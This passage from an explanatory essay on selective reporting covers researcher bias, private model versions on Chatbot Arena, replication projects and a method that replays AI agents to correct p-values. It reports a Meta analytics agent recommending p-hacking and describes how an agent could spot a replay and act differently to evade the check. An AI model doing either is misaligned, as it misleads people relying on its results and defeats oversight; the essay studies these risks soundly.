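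This range shows how much room there is for selection but doesn't measure how much took place. In *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) looked for signs of selection using a survey of the researchers' views taken before the analysis. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it had more positive effects on support for social programmes, and teams that opposed it tended to find more negative effects. Other participants gave lower ratings to the methods of teams with strong views on either side.

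Nobody assigned these views at random, so they may be correlated with differences in training or discipline that also affect the estimates. We also can't tell from the results whether a team chose its analysis before seeing any estimates or because of the result it gave. The experiments that gave political personas to AI agents avoid the first problem because the experimenter assigns the views.

Some of the variation arises when researchers prepare the data, before they analyse it. Huntington-Klein and Pörtner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, had teams of economists each make three estimates of an immigration policy's effect on employment. In the first round, when the teams had the most freedom, the middle half of their estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points. In the second, the organisers prescribed a research design, but the span rose to 4.0 points, largely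 because teams did not follow the design exactly. In the third, the organisers also supplied cleaned data, and the span fell to 2.4 points. A preregistered plan that specifies the method but not how to prepare the data would leave researchers much of this freedom.

### The best of 27 chatbots

AI companies can also choose which version of a product to present for public ranking. Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, ranks AI models using ratings calculated from visitors' votes. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer.

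Singh and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, choose one to release, and keep the other scores private. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, entirely by luck. The public would see one accurate record of real votes, just as the receiver saw one true result when the company reported one test out of twenty.

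LMArena replied that the versions may differ in quality, in which case the company is right to release the best one. It also pointed out that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, and denied that testing more versions is unfair to others. Real differences in quality change the calculation a good deal. If the versions' true quality has a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest-rated one will appear about 45 points better than the average version, and about 36 of those points will be real. Votes after release can gradually remove the other nine.

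But new votes correct the rating only if they are about the model that the public can use. In April 2025, before the paper appeared, Meta's entry near the top of the ranking was an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, not the version it had released. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer and announced changes to its own policies. The released version placed far lower when LMArena added it to the ranking.

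### Dropping the bad days

Technology companies test product changes with A/B tests, which randomly show some users the old version and others the new one. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that helps Meta employees retrieve and check the results. The agent decides which procedures to run, but ordinary, predictable code calculates every number in its reports. This prevents the agent from making up an estimate, but an employee can still use the agent to search for a favourable one.

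Some employees looked for a favourable period within a test. One asked, "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" In a 28-day test of a change that does nothing, the four separate weeks give about a 10% chance of at least one significantly favourable week, compared with 2.5% for a single test. Including 7-day periods that start on other days raises the chance further.

In "a number of sessions", the agent itself recommended p-hacking, for example by removing days with unfavourable results. Suppose a company tests a change that has no effect for 14 days, and the results vary independently from day to day. Dropping the worst day raises the chance of a significantly favourable result from 2.5% to about 6%, and dropping the two worst days raises it to about 12%. Another employee named a date whose removal would make the result significant and asked the agent to look for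 valid reasons to remove it. Daley and colleagues compare this with Asher and colleagues' finding that agents which refuse an open request to p-hack may comply when the user rewords it.

The account gives no figures for how often this happened, so it cannot show whether employees p-hacked more with the agent than without it. It confirms that such requests and suggestions occur in ordinary work, outside any experiment designed to provoke them. Daley and colleagues expect the risk to grow because the agent makes each extra comparison so easy.

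Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, exclusions added after someone had seen the data, and tests extended because of their early results. Employees may still explore the data freely when looking for a fault, but Daley and colleagues want launch decisions to rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration fixed before the test began. Unlike a journal, the company can check analyses that an employee ran through the agent and discarded, but it would miss any run with other tools.

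## Independent replication and re-running as checks on a reported result

Meta can find discarded analyses because its agent keeps a log of them. A reader without a log can still check the reported result by running the code again on the same data, repeating the study on new data, or repeating the whole process by which the analyst chose the reported analysis.

Researchers often use the same words for replication and re-running. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* examined 49 papers on large-scale projects and found that only 23 clearly defined "reproducibility". In 27 of the 49, researchers applied the same analysis to different data, which others call replication.

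Running the code again can expose an invented table or a programming error, but a selected true result, such as the company's thirteenth test, will come out the same every time. Trying other analyses of the same data is a stronger check. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 studies. Reanalysis can show that a result depends on one convenient analytical choice. But if the treated patients happened to do well on outcome thirteen by luck, most sensible analyses of that outcome will give the same result.

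### One success on new data

A researcher who can try ten independent analyses and reports the first success is right about 22% of the time if one hypothesis in ten is true. Suppose another team repeats the reported analysis once on new data, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. The team did not choose the analysis by looking at its own data, so a success multiplies the odds by the full likelihood ratio of 16, from 0.28 to 4.4. This raises the probability that the claim is true to 82%. If the replication fails, the probability falls to less than 6%.

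Independent replication is a check on a reported result only if the second team would have reported a failure. The table shows what a reader should believe if that team can repeat the study several times, each time on new data, and reports only a success.

| Attempts available to the second team | Probability that the claim is true after a reported success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 5 | 55% |
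| 10 | 41% |
| 50 | 23% |

The same problem can arise without anyone deliberately hiding results. If ten teams each attempt a replication once and a journal publishes only a successful one, the reader's confidence in the original result should again be only 41%.

A critic can also report replications selectively. If he runs up to five and reports a failure as soon as he gets one, he will get a failure 67% of the time even if the effect is real. His report should therefore lower the probability that the effect is real only from 22% to 16%.

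### Why selected effects shrink

Even when an effect is real and nobody has made a mistake, a replication usually produces a smaller estimate than the published one. In the earlier example of journals that publish only significant results, a true effect of 1, measured with a standard error of 1, had an average published estimate of 2.49. Replications are not selected for significance, so their estimates average 1, which is 60% lower.

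The exaggeration also misleads anyone planning a replication. A team that believes the effect is 2.49 and wants a 90% chance of detecting it will use a sample about 70% larger than the original. Since the true effect is 1, the team's real chance of detecting it is about 25%.

Ryan Briggs writes in *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research* that published, statistically significant estimates are roughly three times as large as those found in replications. He expects AI to widen the gap between claims made and claims checked, because agents can produce papers much faster than anyone can collect new data. Claims based on regular surveys are an exception, since researchers could retest them cheaply with each new wave.

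### What the large projects found

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported its attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies. It found significant results in 36% of the replications, compared with 97% of the original studies.

The largest recent project covered more fields and was part of SCORE, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA that involved 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The teams used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed each plan in advance. Some teams collected new data, while others found existing data that the original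 authors had not used.

| Result of the replication | Share of papers | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Significant, same pattern as the original | 49.3% | 55.1% |
| Significant, opposing pattern | 9.7% | 8.8% |
| Not significant | 40.4% | 35.8% |

The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The success rate ranged from 42.5% to 63.1% across disciplines, a difference that could be due to chance.

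The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect as large as the original estimate. If the true effect is only 40% as large, a replication with exactly that power will detect it about 45% of the time. A success rate near one half could therefore mean that about half of the claims were true as reported and the rest were false, or that nearly all were true but exaggerated.

The opposing results are harder to explain by chance. If every true effect were zero, about 2.5% of replications would reach significance in the opposite direction from the original, far fewer than the 9.7% observed. Some effects may differ between settings, or some tests may understate the uncertainty.

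The choice of papers may also have affected the rates. Tyner and colleagues sampled papers at random, but teams took on the ones they had the skills and money to repeat. The teams started work on 198 papers and finished 164.

### The dispute over success

Tyner and colleagues also applied thirteen measures of success to the same replications, and the rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%.

The measures can disagree about a single pair of studies. Suppose the original estimate is 2.5 with a standard error of 1, and a larger replication gives 1.0 with a standard error of 0.4. The replication succeeds by the measure that requires a significant result in the same direction, but fails by the measure that requires its 95% confidence interval, here 0.2 to 1.8, to include the original estimate. The second measure, which gave the lowest success rate in the project, is harder for precise replications to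 meet because a narrow interval is more likely to exclude a noisy original estimate.

Combining the original and the replication into one estimate gave the highest rate. If the replication had given 0.6 with a standard error of 0.6, it would not have been significant, but the combined estimate would have been significant. Combining the two means treating the original result as unbiased evidence, although the project included it because it was positive.

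van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, tested several of these measures under conditions like those in SCORE. They assumed a significant original result and calculated how often each measure would give the right verdict. None was reliable at typical sample sizes when the true effect was small or zero. The median replication had 556 participants, for example, and would miss a true correlation of 0.1 about a third of the time. They conclude that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to settle whether a claim replicated.

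Van Aert and colleagues prefer to estimate the effect from both the original study and its replication, correcting the original for selection. If only results with p-values below 0.05 are selected and there is no effect, the original p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.05. A p-value of 0.04 is then unremarkable, and dividing it by 0.05 gives a corrected value of 0.8. With the median sample sizes and no true effect, combining the studies without correction overestimates the correlation by 0.044 on average, while the corrected methods are almost unbiased. When van Aert and colleagues reanalysed the SCORE data, the combined estimates were much closer to the replications than to the originals. The methods rejected the hypothesis of no effect in 59% to 81% of pairs, so many of the original claims may be true but exaggerated.

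### How the threat of replication changes the search

A sender who expects a replication may search for results differently. In the running example, suppose he can run any number of free private trials, each right 70% of the time. Without replication, he can always find enough favourable results, so a sceptical receiver ignores him.

Now suppose an independent team will repeat an adopted treatment with probability r, using a test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. If the replication fails, the sender loses D times the value of adoption, including the adoption itself. If he thinks the treatment works with probability q, reporting a success is worth

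1 − rD(0.95 − 0.75q).

When r is 50% and D is 3, reporting is worth 0.7 to him if the treatment works and −0.425 if it is useless, so he now wants to know whether it works. Since trials are free, he runs them until he is almost certain, and reports only if he concludes that it does. A receiver who knows r and D can believe him. He persuades her 30% of the time instead of never, and almost all her decisions are right.

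The threat of replication must be strong enough to deter a sender from reporting a treatment he knows to be useless. If the penalty for a failed replication, D, is 3 times the value of adoption to him, he will still report the treatment when the chance of replication, r, is below 35%. SCORE replicated 164 papers from an initial sample of 3,900, or about 4%. At that rate, D would have to be 25 times the value of adoption to deter him. But if rD exceeds 5 times that value, even a sender with an effective treatment stays silent, because one in five replications of it would fail by chance.

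The threat is also weaker when he can only reanalyse old data, because reanalysis cannot make him certain. At r = 50% and D = 3, he reports whenever he puts the probability above 0.38. Replication would have to be at least 58% likely for his threshold to reach the receiver's 0.5.

The threat to replicate results and penalize failures must also be credible. If only effective treatments are submitted, a failed replication is almost certainly a false alarm, so the receiver would rather forgive it, and nobody would want to pay for the replication in the first place. A rule fixed in advance therefore has to require both the replications and the penalty.

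### When checking costs the receiver something

Felgenhauer found a similar difficulty with a different check, in which the receiver pays to learn how a reported trial worked. The receiver learns the trial's error rates, but not whether the sender hid other trials.

When the sender can freely design public trials, checking is worthless to the judge and persuasion fails, because she cannot promise to acquit when a check leaves her belief at exactly 0.5. Felgenhauer shows that persuasion becomes possible again if the rules allow only a perfect investigation or a meaningless one, provided that the burden of checking is small enough. Persuasion is also possible if the judge can commit in advance to a standard, and her best one is to convict after a check only if she is certain.

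Private trials can work without such rules, because the judge's suspicion of hidden results makes the prosecutor start with a good investigation. She must still check some reports, or he would send only shams. But she cannot check every report, because then he would never send a sham and checking would be a waste.

Suppose that, in the running example, a correct verdict is worth 1 to the judge and a check costs her 0.05. A sham investigation, which always returns "guilty", costs the prosecutor 10% of what a conviction is worth to him. In one of Felgenhauer's equilibria, the prosecutor starts with a perfect investigation. If it clears the defendant, he orders a sham 2.3% of the time and otherwise gives up. The judge checks 90% of "guilty" reports and accepts the rest.

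Neither side can do better. A sham escapes a check 10% of the time, which just covers its cost. Shams make up 5% of the "guilty" reports, so 5% of checks prevent a wrongful conviction, which just covers the cost of checking. If a sham cost only 1% of the prize, the receiver would have to check 99% of the reports. Lowering the cost of a sham does not make shams more common in this equilibrium, but the receiver has to check more reports to keep them rare.

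### Replaying the choice of analysis

A reader usually cannot ask a human researcher to forget a data set and choose an analysis again. An AI agent can start afresh from the same instructions, and Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct its p-values. Their method has four steps:

1. The agent analyses the full data and reports one analysis, its p-value and the code.
2. A program draws many smaller random samples from the data and runs the reported code on each. It separates the samples where the p-value is at least as low as the original from the rest.
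3. Fresh copies of the agent analyse samples from both groups, with the original instructions.
4. The researcher counts how often the copies choose the original analysis in each group.

If the agent chooses the analysis more often when its p-value is low, the results influenced the choice. The selection multiplier is the probability that the agent chooses the analysis when its p-value is at least that low, divided by the overall probability that it chooses it. The corrected p-value is the reported one times the multiplier. If u is the reported p-value, and a₁ and a₀ are the shares of copies that choose the analysis in the favourable and unfavourable groups, then

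corrected p = u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀).

If there is no effect, the agent that reports analysis A with probability 1 − p chooses A half of the time overall, but 97.5% of the time when p is 0.05 or less. The multiplier at 0.05 is therefore 0.975/0.5 = 1.95, and a reported 0.05 becomes 0.0975. An agent that reported an analysis only when it was significant would have a multiplier of 20, so a reported 0.04 would become 0.8, as in the correction for selected originals.

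In the immigration example, Luna reported p = 0.0123. Copies of the agent worked on random sets of 16 of the 46 countries. They chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable samples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. The formula gives a corrected p-value of 0.030, so the finding remains statistically significant.

| Data | Agent | Selection multiplier | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | GPT-6-Luna | 2.42 | 0.030 |
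| Minimum wage | GPT-6-Luna | 1.72 | 0.043 |
| Minimum wage | GPT-6.1-Terra | 1.79 | 0.051 |
| Minimum wage | GPT-6.1-Sol | 1.98 | 0.053 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of about 1 on the minimum-wage data, so its p-value needed no correction. Luna's corrected p-value of 0.043 is uncertain because the number of replays was limited, and allowing for that gives an upper bound of 0.052.

The correction was much larger in the zero-effect experiment, where 98% of Luna's findings had been significant. The median multiplier was 19, close to that of an agent that reports only significant results. After correction, only 5.1% of the findings remained significant. In the three real data sets with a made-up or shuffled treatment, 5.9% remained significant.

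The method also misses some real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test was significant 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a single test chosen in advance. With a prior of 0.3 and a false-positive rate of 5%, a significant result should raise the receiver's belief to 0.81 if it comes from the corrected test and 0.87 if it comes from the test chosen in advance. Luna's uncorrected report should leave it at about 0.30.

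Replays take far longer than running the code again. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it. The larger set of simulations used 640 replays for each finding, and in 19 of 99 cases no copy chose the original analysis. In those cases, the method gives no estimate, and the finding counts as not significant.

### What the method assumes

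The correction covers the agent's choices but not the user's. Gunsilius and colleagues assume that the user fixed the instructions without looking at the data. A user who tries twenty prompts and sends only the best corrected result is reporting selectively, like the company with twenty outcomes. Adding replays until the upper bound falls below 0.05 would also be optional stopping.

The agent's code must also calculate the test the agent describes, and someone must judge correctly whether two runs chose the same analysis. In the main procedure, the agent makes that judgement. For the minimum-wage data, Gunsilius and colleagues had a stronger model check Luna's answers.

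Stable selection is harder to guarantee. It requires the multiplier from the small samples to be at least as large as the one for the full data, apart from an error that disappears as the data grow. Suppose the agent's choice depends on a rival outcome with a t-statistic of 3 in the full data. In samples a tenth of the size, that statistic would average only about 0.95, and the agent might choose differently. If it did, the replays would measure the wrong multiplier, and running more of them would not correct the error.

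Even when all these assumptions hold, the correction deals only with chance and selection. If staff recorded outcomes in a way that favoured the treatment, every subsample would contain the same bias, but new data collected by independent staff could expose it.

### An agent that expects a replay

Gunsilius and colleagues took care that nothing in the agent's workspace showed that the run was a replay. In early runs, agents had noticed that the sample size in the data did not match the description and spent time trying to reconcile the two, so the researchers changed the description as well. They did not test an agent that knew it might be replayed.

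Replays can still measure how the agent selects results even if it knows about them, as long as it cannot tell a replay from an original run. It then has to behave the same way in both. Knowing about replays might even make the agent more careful.

Re-running can fail as a check if the agent can tell a replay from the original run. The agent could search for significance in the original run and choose an analysis at random whenever it recognised a replay. The simulated trials had nine outcomes at two dates, or 18 basic analyses, so a random choice would pick the original about 5.6% of the time in both groups. The multiplier would then be close to 1, and the false finding would keep its low p-value. The agent would not need to remember what it had reported. The assumption of stable selection rules out this behaviour, but the replays would not reveal it.

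Sample size is an obvious way to tell a replay from the original study. The minimum-wage study surveyed 410 restaurants, while each replay used 150. Sonnet named the original paper in 18.7% of its logs, so an agent that also remembered the size of the survey could notice the difference. There is no evidence that any agent did, and nothing in the logs of the immigration replays suggested that Luna had noticed the missing countries.

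A user could produce the same behaviour with an instruction such as "if there are fewer than 1,000 participants, choose an outcome at random". Anyone checking the result therefore needs to see the full instructions and, ideally, run the replays themselves. They could also make the original run harder to recognise by giving the agent samples of many different sizes without telling it which one counts. A replication on data collected after the agent has committed to its analysis avoids the problem, because the agent no longer has a choice to make.
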